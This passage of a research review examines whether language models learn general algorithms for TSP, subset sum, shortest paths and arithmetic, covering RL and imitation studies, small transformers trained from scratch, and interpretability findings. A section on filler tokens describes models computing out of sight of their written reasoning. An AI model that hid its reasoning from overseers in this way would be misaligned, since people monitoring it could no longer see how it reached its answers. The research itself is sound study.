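| o3 | 74.0% | 65.1% | 87.4% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 61.9% | 54.3% | 99.3% | 98.5% |

Over all ten problems, the trained model gave valid answers 93.1% of the time, with an average quality of 46.6%, compared with 62.1% and 36.2% for GPT-4o. The abstract of *Forge* instead lists GPT-4o's scores as 29.6% and 14.6%, which are the untrained Qwen model's scores in the results table.

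The trained model gave more valid answers on the route tasks than o3 or any other general model tested, but those answers were poor. Its valid answers had an average quality of about 29%, compared with 88% for o3's, calculated by dividing each model's overall average quality by its share of valid answers.

### Valid tours that are far too long

Neither version of the study breaks down the main results for the route tasks, but a smaller experiment trained the model on the TSP alone. After training with the best mix of easy and hard maps, all of its tours were valid, compared with 4% before. Their average quality was 29.0%, or about 3.4 times the length of the reference tour. In the introduction to *Forge*, Li and colleagues describe a valid route three times longer than necessary as useless in practice.

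Every pair of cities on these maps is connected, so listing the cities in numerical order would be enough for 100% validity.

An arbitrary tour might also score close to 29%. The generator draws the distances at random from a fixed range, which neither version states. If the range were 10 to 100, the roads in an arbitrary tour of 50 cities would average 55 and those in a good tour roughly 15, so the arbitrary tour would score about 27%. A different range would give a different figure, so this calculation shows only that the model might have done no better than an arbitrary order.

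Results from changing the reward suggest the same thing. When the reward did not use reference tours, 90% of the model's answers were valid, and average quality was 25.6% across all answers, or about 28% across valid tours alone. When the reward did use reference tours, the average for valid tours ranged from 28% to 29% across six training schedules. Rewarding shorter tours therefore seems to have barely shortened the valid ones. The 25.6% figure is somewhat doubtful, because a results table in *Forge* gives the same figure as an average over all ten problems.

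The scoring rule alone does not explain this. It rewards validity more than quality, but when all the answers to an instance are valid, their scores differ only by tour length, and GRPO reinforces the shorter tours. The 4,096-token limit also leaves room for a simple heuristic. Listing the nearest unvisited city 50 times takes a few hundred tokens, provided the model can find each one in the prompt's list of distances. The nearest-neighbour heuristic should score well above 29%, because the reference method starts with nearest-neighbour tours and then improves them. The trained model had evidently not learned to apply even this rule consistently.

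The model had most likely learned mainly what a valid tour looks like. Comparing its tours with ones that visit the cities in numerical order on the same maps would test this directly. The result also shows that a high share of valid answers can be weak evidence of generalisation. These maps had 45 to 55 cities and the training maps had at most 45, so the model's skill did extend to slightly larger instances, but that skill may have been only listing every city once.

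In the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the model has to find a loop along existing roads that visits as many points as possible. A loop that misses some points seems to count as valid but get a lower quality score. If so, a valid answer is easier to find than in the standard problem, where the loop must visit every point.

Rewarding solution quality helped when the model trained on all ten problems. In *Forge*, a model rewarded only for valid answers reached an average quality of 17.8%, compared with 46.6% for the model whose reward also depended on quality. Li and colleagues explain that the first model could earn the full reward early in training with any valid solution, so training did not push it towards better ones.

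### Subset sum and related problems

The results on the subset tasks are more encouraging. The average quality of the model's valid answers rose from about 57% before training to about 84% after. Neither version gives a separate score for subset sum, so how much each of the three problems contributed is unclear.

The subset-sum instances in the test are also easy in that many different subsets reach the target. Each instance contains 15 to 20 numbers between 1 and 15, and the generator plants a solution of 10 to 15 of them. The training lists had at most 15 numbers from the same range. For a typical list of 18 numbers with a planted subset of 12, roughly 2,500 subsets reach the target.

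A solver can therefore reach the target by getting close and then exchanging one or two numbers. Using as many numbers as possible, as these instances require, is harder, but starting with the smallest numbers largely achieves this. A high score would show that the model can add small numbers, keep track of its choices and correct a near miss. A separate test would be needed to show that it can find the only solution in a list of large numbers.

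### Imitation compared with reward

*Forge* also compares reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on 10,000 answers from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking. The answers, 1,000 for each problem, all had a quality above 50%. After this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B gave valid answers to 22.0% of the route tasks, with an average quality of 16.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the model overfit to particular solution patterns, while reinforcement learning taught it strategies that transfer.

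The quality of the valid answers complicates this conclusion, since it was about 76% for the model trained by imitation, compared with 29% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. These figures are not directly comparable, because the imitation model may have succeeded mainly on easier instances, but they are not evidence that reinforcement learning taught the better method for finding routes. On the subset tasks, the imitation model gave valid answers 68.0% of the time. The quality of those answers was about 91%, compared with 84% for the reinforcement learning model.

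The amount of data may matter more than the choice between imitation and reward. Jiang and colleagues obtained 89% valid tours with a gap of 2.3% by imitation alone, using 500 times as many TSP examples as *Forge*. Their maps were also easier to learn from in some ways. When cities have coordinates, two cities close to a third must also be fairly close to each other. Random distances have no such pattern, and a map of 50 cities requires 1,225 of them instead of 50 pairs of coordinates. The training answers also differed, because Jiang and colleagues' model imitated finished tours and the model in *Forge* imitated another model's reasoning. A fair comparison would use the same maps, prompts and number of instances for both training methods.

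### Transfer to other tasks

Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on the ten optimisation problems raised the average score on five benchmarks in other subjects from 50.4 to 53.6.

| Benchmark | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KORBench (logic) | 42.9 | 44.1 | 30.1 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 72.4 | 74.6 | 66.2 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 30.0 | 32.1 | 21.4 |
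| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 33.3 | 37.4 | 18.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.5 | 79.6 | 55.8 |

The gains from reinforcement learning are consistent but modest. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the rise of 4.1 points amounts to eight more correct answers and could be chance. The largest gain was in following instructions, which the training directly rewarded by penalising badly formatted answers. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to a transferable "optimization mindset" of proposing and refining solutions. This is hard to reconcile with the TSP results, because training on the TSP alone raised the average to 52.9 even though the model's tours remained more than three times too long.

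The same figure weakens their claim that the transfer comes from training on a greater variety of problems. Training on three problems gave an average of 53.0, five gave 52.9, seven gave 53.1 and all ten gave 53.6. One problem therefore produced most of the gain, and the differences between the runs with three or more problems could be due to chance. Training on mathematics problems instead gave 53.9, and combining them with the optimisation problems gave 54.2.

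Larger and more specialised models also improved after the same kind of training. Qwen2.5-14B's score on the five benchmarks rose from 59.8 to 63.1, and its share of valid answers on the optimisation problems rose from 36.2% to 78.6%. The benchmark score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a small reasoning model, rose from 53.8 to 58.4, but the model still gave valid answers to only 32.3% of the optimisation problems.

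None of these benchmarks shows whether a method learned on one optimisation problem carries over to another. When Li and colleagues trained on the TSP alone, they reported scores on the TSP and the five outside benchmarks, but not on subset sum or the other eight problems. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on all seven of their problems together. On vehicle routing, it gave valid answers 93% of the time with a gap of 4.50%, close to the result of the model trained on that problem alone. This shows that one model can learn to solve several types of problem, but it was tested only on types it had been trained on.

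Subset sum and knapsack would make a good pair for a direct test of transfer, because both can be solved by dynamic programming that fills in a table one item at a time. A model that had learned this method for subset sum might need only a few examples to adapt it to knapsack. Since it might also improve just by learning the answer format, a control model could train on an unrelated task whose answers are also lists of item numbers. If the subset-sum model then learned knapsack from fewer examples than the control, the advantage would probably come from the shared method.

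## Small models trained from scratch

Researchers who train a small model from random weights control every example it sees. If they leave out all routes above a certain length, they can be sure that the model is not recalling answers when it succeeds on longer ones. They can also change the data, the training method or the way the model answers while keeping the other two fixed.

Small models may not behave like large ones. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared small transformers trained on single tasks with pretrained language models and found differences that their shared architecture cannot explain. The small transformers' ability to handle longer inputs depended strongly on the position encoding, which is how the network marks each token's place in the text, and different tasks needed different encodings. A small model's failure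 on longer inputs may therefore be due to its encoding rather than a general limit of transformers.

### Shortest paths on new maps

*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used this control to separate generalisation to other maps from generalisation to longer routes. The task is to find a shortest path between two points on a grid in which some connections are blocked. This is much easier than the TSP, because the route doesn't have to visit every point and fast exact algorithms exist. If a shortest path from *i* to *j* passes through *k*, it consists of a shortest path from *i* to *k* followed by one from *k* to *j*, so a model that can solve short routes can already find the parts of long ones. The TSP has no such simple rule, since joining the best tours of two halves of a map rarely gives the best tour of the whole.

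The model was an eight-layer transformer with Meta's Llama architecture. Training began with 10 million random walks, about 1.3 billion tokens, which covered all the maps and taught the model which points are neighbours. At this stage it could reach a destination without using a blocked connection, but it never found a shortest path, and its routes were roughly 14 times too long.

Tong and colleagues then fine-tuned it on shortest paths of up to 20 steps, all from one map of 2,000 points. The prompt gives the start and the destination, and the model writes a series of compass directions without a chain of thought. Writing directions instead of the names of points prevents the model from repeating memorised sequences of names.

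The test used three other maps, which had 900 to 2,500 points and shared none of them with the training map. On routes of lengths seen in training, the best models found a shortest path more than 90% of the time. Even a model trained on a fairly small share of the possible routes averaged 94%.

These models must have learned a rule that works on any map they know, because their training contained no shortest paths on the test maps for them to recall. Tong and colleagues suggest that the rule is to move to a neighbouring point closer to the destination. As evidence, they trained a small network to estimate the remaining distance from the model's internal activations. On a new map, this network placed the distance in the correct two-step band up to 86% of the time.

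However, the model had already trained on random walks through the test maps, though not on shortest paths in them. A TSP prompt is more demanding because it presents a new map that the model has to take in while solving the problem.

### Transfer to longer routes

The same models did much worse on routes longer than 20 steps, even on the training map. To find out why, Tong and colleagues split each long route into halves of a length seen in training and tested the models on each half separately.

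| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Single half correct | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Both halves correct | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct, when both halves are | 81.1% | 58.9% |

If the model made independent errors at a constant rate, it would solve a whole route about as often as it solves both halves. It would then solve about 80% of routes of 31 to 40 steps, but it actually solves 53%. Accumulated errors therefore explain only part of the decline. Tong and colleagues call the rest recursive instability, meaning the model cannot reliably chain pieces it can solve separately.

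The length of the text does not explain the fall in accuracy either, because the random walks in the first stage of training were much longer than any of the shortest paths. Nor does the requirement that the route be as short as possible, because accuracy still fell substantially with length when Tong and colleagues accepted any route that reached the destination.

The model's errors also changed as routes got longer. On routes of 10 to 20 steps, 80% of its wrong answers reached the destination by a detour, and the other 20% never arrived. On routes of 40 to 50 steps, 45% were detours, 49% never arrived and 6% used a blocked connection. The model still represented the map well but often failed to find a route to a distant point.

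This suggests that the model may fail because it cannot judge the distance to faraway destinations, rather than because it cannot join solved pieces. When Tong and colleagues test the two halves separately, they give the model the midpoint. On the full route, it has to choose its first steps towards a destination farther away than any in its shortest-path training. If it chooses steps by estimating the remaining distance, it may have learned to estimate only distances up to 20. If this explanation is right, the model should go wrong mainly at the start of a long route and recover once the destination is within 20 steps.

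Adding routes of 32 and 34 steps, about 1% of the training data, recovered much of the lost accuracy, raising it to nearly 90% on 30-step routes. Routes of 22 and 24 steps helped little, even when they made up 12% of the data, and routes of 80 steps made results worse. The model can therefore learn to handle longer routes from a few examples, but once training includes 32-step routes, accuracy on 30-step routes no longer measures generalisation beyond the training lengths.

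Another approach is to keep each stretch of reasoning short. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports Sudoku experiments in which a model reasons in segments linked by summaries. The segments stayed about as long as in training, while the total length of the reasoning varied by orders of magnitude. According to the paper, this is much easier than ordinary length generalisation, which is still hard to achieve reliably at lengths many times those seen in training.

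### Training data, reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Tong and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of training data, including more pairs of start and destination worked better than including several different shortest paths for each pair. With a small training set, accuracy on the new maps was 94% with one path per pair and 82% with up to 32 paths for each of fewer pairs.

They then varied two properties of the pairs: coverage, the share of the map's points that appear in training, and diversity, the number of destinations paired with each starting point. Coverage mattered more. Increasing diversity as far as possible raised accuracy from 8% to 29% when training included 4% of the points, and from 47% to 91% when it included 32%. High coverage with one destination per starting point gave 78%.

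This finding also held for a larger, pretrained model. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on school-style mathematics problems, using about 1,000 examples in each of two categories and about 200 in a third. On problems about gains and losses, accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when the examples covered as many combinations of arithmetic operations as possible, but only to 72% when each problem came with ten solutions. They did not repeat the test on longer problems, so this part of the study does not show whether the failure on long routes also carries over to the larger model.

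Tong and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to partly fine-tuned models, rewarding only correct shortest paths. On new maps and on longer routes, the resulting models never outperformed the best model trained by imitation. But reinforcement learning remained stable for 20 passes through the data, while imitation training began to overfit after several.

This result seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' claim in *Forge* that reinforcement learning teaches transferable strategies and imitation does not. Imitation had an advantage here, because a program can generate any number of perfect shortest paths. Tong and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to help more when the training examples are noisy or good solutions are hard to produce, as they are for large TSP maps.

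In a test of extra computation at answer time, the model wrote ten routes and a program kept either the most common or the shortest. This raised accuracy, more so when the program kept the shortest, but accuracy still fell with length at about the same rate. The model trained by reinforcement learning matched a single answer from the imitation model only with this extra computation. Tong and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had narrowed the range of routes it produced.

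The experiment left out written reasoning, so its results apply to models that answer directly. Giving a model ten attempts differs from letting it write one long chain of thought, in which it could choose a midpoint and plan each half separately.

### *Faith and Fate*

Much of this research responds to *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which argued that language models solve multi-step problems by matching pieces of them to computations seen in training. Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 and fine-tuned GPT-3, so they controlled only the training examples they added.

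The three tasks were multiplying whole numbers, solving a logic puzzle in which clues determine who lives in which house and with what pet, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without picking two that are adjacent. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit products right.

The third task resembles subset sum in that dynamic programming decides, for each number, whether to include it. If $a_i$ is the *i*-th number and $b_i$ the best sum from the first *i* numbers, the rule is

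$$b_i = \max(b_{i-1},\; b_{i-2} + a_i).$$

For the list 3, 5, 4, the best sums after each number are 3, 5 and 3 + 4 = 7. This method needs only one entry per number in the list, unlike the subset-sum table, so it stays fast however large the numbers are.

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 number-selection problems and 41,000 puzzles. The model was nearly perfect on new instances of the sizes in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training on written intermediate steps did not prevent the drop. They also spent about $90,000 to continue training on multiplication long after the model had mastered the familiar sizes, in case a general method emerged late, but none did.

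For number selection, the high accuracy at familiar sizes means little. The lists had at most five numbers, each from −5 to 5, so only 177,155 lists are possible, and the training set contained about 80% of them. The range of lengths was also so short that training did little to favour a rule that works for lists of any length.

The main evidence for matching is that, in multiplication and number selection, the partial computations behind correct answers had appeared in the training data significantly more often than those behind wrong ones. Dziri and colleagues counted a partial computation as appearing only if all the steps leading to it appeared with it.

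A model that reused familiar pieces would show this correlation. But calculations with zeros and small digits may be both more common and easier, and then a model that followed a general procedure with occasional errors would show it too. A better test would train two models on different data and check whether each does better on the partial computations in its own training set.

Dziri and colleagues also found that 82.3% of correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size missing from that training set, had at least one mistake in the written steps. They took this as a sign of memorisation. It at least shows that the written steps did not always produce the answer.

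### Learning to combine known steps

A model might learn every step of a method and still be unable to combine them. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training models with the Llama architecture from scratch on four tasks and their component steps. Two of the tasks were multiplication and the number-selection problem from *Faith and Fate*.

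In one of the new tasks, the model starts at a word in a list and jumps to the word whose first two characters match the last two of the current one. It repeats this, writing down the right-hand neighbour of each word it visits. The model was trained at the same time on simpler tasks, including copying a list, copying it backwards and following the jumps without looking at the neighbours.

The 150-million-parameter model learned all the simpler tasks, but it needed about a million examples to learn the combined one, roughly ten times as many as for all the simpler tasks together. Models trained on the combined task alone did about as well, so training on the simpler tasks first had hardly helped. The overall result was the same for the other three tasks.

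For comparison, Thomm and colleagues built a search program that received the simpler tasks as ready-made building blocks and learned to combine them from a single example. The comparison favours the program, because its designers had built in the fact that the solution consists of those blocks. It does show that the combined task adds little information given that fact.

These models eventually mastered the combined tasks, but the tests used instances like those in training. The result is therefore about how much data a model needs, not how well it handles larger instances. It suggests that a model that can add, compare numbers and look up an entry may still need many examples of the complete method before it can fill in a subset-sum table.

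Sun, Hu and colleagues, in *OMEGA* (2025), tested the combination of skills in pretrained Qwen models, fine-tuning them on problems from 40 mathematical templates. The benchmark separates three ways in which a test problem can differ from those in training:

| Type | Example in training | Example in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: the same method on a more complex problem | count rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | do the same for a twelve-sided figure |
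| Compositional: two methods learned separately | find the common factor of two numbers; find the roots of a polynomial | find the common factor of two polynomials |
| Transformative: a familiar kind of problem that calls for a new approach | count words by listing cases | count all possible words, then subtract those that break the rules |

Reinforcement learning brought clear gains on exploratory problems, mainly from easy to medium complexity, but limited gains on compositional problems and almost none on transformative ones. The compositional result agrees with that of Thomm and colleagues. The exploratory gains look more encouraging than Tong and colleagues' results on long routes, but the Qwen models had already learned a great deal of mathematics, so fine-tuning may only have made them more reliable at methods they could already use.

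### Systematic errors on longer additions

Researchers often take failure on longer inputs as a sign that a model never learned the algorithm. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), for example, cites the view that such models may rely on shortcuts that work only at the input lengths used in training. *It Ain't That Bad* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) identifies one such shortcut exactly.

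A three-layer transformer trained on 10,000 additions of numbers with up to three digits became almost perfect on new three-digit sums but got every longer sum wrong. In the training data, zeros filled the unused places in front of each number, so its thousands digit was always 0. The model gave 1,054 for 349 + 705, which is correct, and also for 1,349 + 2,705, which should be 4,054.

The model was ignoring the thousands digit. Xu and colleagues checked all 100 million pairs of numbers below 10,000, and every answer matched the formula

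$$(a \bmod 1000) + (b \bmod 1000),$$

where "mod 1000" means the remainder after division by 1,000, or simply the last three digits.

The model had learned a procedure that gives a definite answer for any pair of numbers, so its errors fit neither recitation nor random slips. The training examples did not distinguish this procedure from ordinary addition, because if a digit is always 0, a rule that ignores it fits the data as well as one that uses it. When Xu and colleagues instead trained the model on numbers ending in 0, it ignored the last digit. The cause was a digit position that never varied in training, and testing on longer numbers is only one way to encounter such a position.

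The same could happen with subset sum. A model trained on lists of at most ten numbers might ignore the eleventh. It would still answer correctly whenever the first ten contain a solution, so overall accuracy could hide the problem. Placing a necessary number at each position in turn would reveal it.

Xu and colleagues obtained the same result with three sizes of small model and suggest that it may extend to large language models. This error seems unlikely in large models, since they learn from numbers of many lengths. When Bie and colleagues tested large models on long additions, the main mistakes were misaligned digits and wrong carries. Small transformers still struggle to extend binary addition to longer numbers unless the text includes explicit hints about each digit's position, according to *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026).

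### Computation behind meaningless text

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a model can do useful computation while writing meaningless text.

Their task is a version of triple matching. Each item on a list is a short row of digits, and the model must decide whether the list contains three items whose digits add up to a multiple of ten in every position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three items qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

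Pfau and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter model from scratch on 10 million examples. On lists of 12 items of three digits each, it was right 66% of the time when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing, and every time when it first wrote a long row of dots. It did not need the dots on lists of six items.

The dots help because each one gives the network another position at which to compute. In one layer, each dot's position can add up a different pair of items, and in the next it can check for a third item that completes the sum. Fourteen items form 91 pairs, and the model wrote 184 dots. To test whether the model used the dots for this computation, Pfau and colleagues froze all but the last attention layer and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of the dots.

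The model learned this when half of its training examples contained dots and the other half contained a chain of thought that listed the sum of every pair in a fixed order. When all the examples contained dots, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, no better than when the model answered immediately. In eight out of nine runs, chains in which later steps depended on earlier results did not help either.

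Filler tokens cannot replace a chain of thought when each step needs the previous result. Ordinary human reasoning is mostly of this kind, so large models may rarely learn to use filler from ordinary text. Pfau and colleagues cite earlier tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not benefit from filler.

The experiment did not test lists longer than those in training, so it provides no evidence of size generalisation. But it gives a reason to rely less on written reasoning as a guide to a model's method, because a correct answer after irrelevant or faulty text could come from computation that the text does not show. Such hidden computation is another possible explanation for the correct products with wrong working in *Faith and Fate*.

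*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) defines reasoning as a robust procedure for solving instances of a problem, whether or not the model writes out its steps. The benchmark turns the execution of standard algorithms into text. It builds on *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022), which selected 30 algorithms from a widely used textbook. A program can generate examples of any size, so researchers can train a model on some sizes and test it on others. All the algorithms run in polynomial time, which excludes exact TSP methods such as Held–Karp.

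### Subset sum, knapsack and the TSP

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model from scratch on text versions of subset sum or the TSP and then tested it on larger instances. The closest evidence comes from specialised networks.

*KNARsack* (2025) trained a network to imitate the dynamic-programming method for knapsack. One part fills in the table, and another traces back through it to find which items to pack, much like recovering a subset from the subset-sum table. Training a single network for the whole task was too unstable to give good results.

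The network had trouble when table entries were larger than any in training. The tracing part also failed to generalise to larger instances when it received the items' values as well as the table. It does not need the values, because the completed table already reflects them. As in Xu and colleagues' additions, the failure seems to come from what the training data allow the network to rely on, so removing a misleading input can help more than adding examples.

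*An Efficient Diffusion-based Non-Autoregressive Solver for Traveling Salesman Problem* (2025) reports results for five earlier TSP networks trained on maps of 100 cities and tested on TSPLIB. On a map of 150 cities, four of the five came within 1% of the best tour length. All five did worse on a map of 127 cities, with gaps of 3.9% to 5.9%. The arrangement of the cities can evidently matter more than their number when maps are moderately larger than those used in training.

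These networks can also be very accurate. On the 52-city map berlin52, POMO's tour was 0.03% longer than the shortest possible tour, compared with 4.54% for the Qwen model that Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned. The Qwen model had the harder task of writing valid tours as text.

*GeoRouteNet* (2026) follows a similar plan, training on 50-city problems and testing on 100-city problems and 27 TSPLIB maps. It reports one training run per version of the network, so small differences between versions could be due to chance.

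In *Recycling computational processes of dynamic programming for combinatorial optimization problems* (July 2026), Todaka, Yamamoto and Akashi studied subset sum and the travelling salesman problem without using a language model. For each, they ran an exact algorithm for a related problem and fitted a simple linear formula to its table. For 14 cities, the table for the longest tour led to short tours with an average gap of 1.03%. For subset sum, a table of reachable sums led to the subset with the most numbers 91.8% of the time. The exact algorithm does most of the computation in both cases, so the results show how much information such tables contain but not whether a language model could learn to produce them.

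## What is found inside the models

Researchers can rarely identify a model's method from its accuracy alone. If they have the network's weights, they can inspect every number it computes, and some use this access to look for the method directly. Most of their detailed results are about simple arithmetic, which every method for subset sum or the TSP needs.

### How researchers trace a computation

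The main technique is activation patching, which swaps internal activity between two inputs. Suppose a model correctly completes "226 − 68 =" with 158. To find the parts of the network responsible, researchers take three steps:

1. They run the model on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and store the output of every part of the network.
2. They run it on "226 − 68 =" again, but replace the output of one part with the stored output from the other prompt.
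3. They check whether 158 has become less likely and 38 more likely.

If the probabilities hardly change, that part probably matters little for subtraction. Repeating the swap for each part gives a circuit, the set of parts that together produce the answer.

Researchers also switch off parts of the network (ablation) and train probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity, such as a running total, from the network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Patching and ablation can show that the model uses it, because researchers change the computation and measure the effect on the answer.

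### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used these techniques to test whether language models do arithmetic with a general algorithm or from memory. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For Llama3-8B, every operand and answer was at most 1,000, so each was a single token.

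In that model, a few attention units copy the two numbers and the operation sign to the last position in the text. The small networks in the second half of the layers then produce the answer there. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced all activity outside this circuit with its average, the circuit retained 96% of the full model's performance, measured by how highly it scored the correct answer.

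Within those small networks, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for each operation. Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. Each neuron adds a little to the score of the correct answer, and together they usually make that score the highest. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern.

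To test whether the patterns matter, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than it fell on other problems. Neurons for other patterns still supported the correct answer, so accuracy did not fall to zero. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen from all the patterns that fit a problem, reduced accuracy almost to zero.

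Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a bag of heuristics. It is not a lookup table, which would store the answer to each problem separately, because the circuit uses the same few thousand neurons for all of the about 500,000 additions in which both numbers and the answer lie between 0 and 1,000. It is not the schoolbook method either, because nothing in the circuit works through the digits in order and carries from one column to the next. They note that models that read each digit as a separate token might work differently.

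The line between such a bag of heuristics and an algorithm is not sharp. A result that ends in 8 and lies between 150 and 159 must be 158, so a complete set of pattern detectors could be exact within a limited range. Unlike an algorithm, it would fail outside that range, since a neuron that detects results between 150 and 180 does not help with a result of 15,000.

### Numbers on circles

Other studies of similar models found more regular structure. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent each number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, for example, numbers with the same last digit share a position. The models add two numbers by combining their positions on each circle,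 much as adding hours to a time moves the hand around a clock.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by patching in the activity that their formula predicted for a number, which had most of the effect of patching in the activity the model had produced. The formula worked less well for some other tasks, including whole-number division.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition mechanism for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers patched activity from this question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. Switching off 28 neurons in one layer reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%.

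These neurons form groups, one for each circle. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account by the company behind much of the work, uses 6 + 8 as an example. The groups separately compute the sum's remainder, which is 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5, and 4 when divided by 10. Those remainders fit 4, 14, 24 and so on, and the larger circles distinguish between these. The explanation is incomplete, because the researchers had to strengthen the signals on the circles to about ten times their normal size to control the answer reliably.

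The month problems also help to explain why models do worse on reworded problems. When Llama-3.1-8B gave the wrong month, patching showed that in 63% of cases it had computed the correct sum and then made a mistake converting it to a month. A model that fails on a reworded problem may therefore have applied the right method but translated the result incorrectly.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised table of one-digit sums to find that the sum ends in 5, since the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The model combines these results to get 95.

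The table entry for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In one academic citation, the model predicted the publication year 1995 by adding the journal's volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Their method uses a simplified copy of the model and gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

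These findings are more compatible than their names suggest. Neurons that respond to a range of results give the approximate size of the answer, and those that respond to remainders give its exact final digits. Nikankin and colleagues regard the circles as part of a larger mechanism, so the disagreement is partly about how to describe the same computation.

Transformers can also learn an exact algorithm. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, a 2024 study of 46 small models trained from scratch, reports that many of them exceed 99.999% accuracy. It also gives causal evidence that they add and subtract digit by digit from left to right. The heuristics in large models therefore probably come from how those models read numbers and what they train on, not from a limit of the architecture.

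### Why ordinary training fails on multiplication

Multiplication requires a model to combine many intermediate results. In 12 × 34, the last digit comes from 2 × 4 = 8. The tens digit needs 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives 0 and carries 1. The hundreds digit is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, so the product is 408. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, the running sum for position *k* is

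$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1},$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the amount carried from the previous position. The last digit of $\hat{c}_k$ is the answer's digit at that position, and the rest carries over.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on products of four-digit numbers, showing it only the question and the answer. It got about 81% of individual digits right, but fewer than 1% of whole products. It soon learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never learned four of the middle ones, which depend on the most digit products. A 12-layer model did no better. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that each reduce the error, and both models reached a point where no small step led towards the missing computation. However, Bai and colleagues cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached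 95% accuracy.

The same two-layer network got every test product right when trained differently, with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, the training examples included written partial products and running sums. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the question and the answer remained. The network had to compute the removed steps internally.

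Bai and colleagues examined how the successful network multiplied. In the first layer, attention picks out pairs of digits and stores information about their products at different positions in the text. In the second layer, it retrieves the products needed for each digit of the answer. Using a probe, the researchers could decode the running sum accurately from this network, but much less accurately from the network that had failed.

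Based on this finding, Bai and colleagues returned to ordinary training but added a second goal, making the running sum at each position readable from the second layer's attention. With this extra signal and no written steps, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy. The network could therefore represent a solution, but training on answers alone had not found it. All the test numbers had four digits, as in training, so the experiment does not show whether the method extends to longer numbers.

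*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty of multiplication to the layout of the text. Writing the digits in a single line separates digits that the calculation needs to combine. When a grid holds the digit products, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough.

### Attention on longer inputs

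*Attend or Perish* (2025) examined what happens inside a model when inputs become longer than those in training. For each of its six tasks, a program can list exactly which earlier tokens the model needs to write the next one. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on each task and measured how much of its attention went to the needed tokens.

| Task | Accuracy, familiar lengths | Accuracy, new lengths | Attention on needed tokens, familiar lengths | Attention on needed tokens, new lengths |
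|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 96% | 54% | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| Addition | 97% | 2% | 13.8% | 7.8% |
| Multiplication | 86% | 0% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| Tracking stored bits | 100% | 99% | 18.5% | 14.6% |
| Translating symbols | 100% | 0% | 16.7% | 3.8% |
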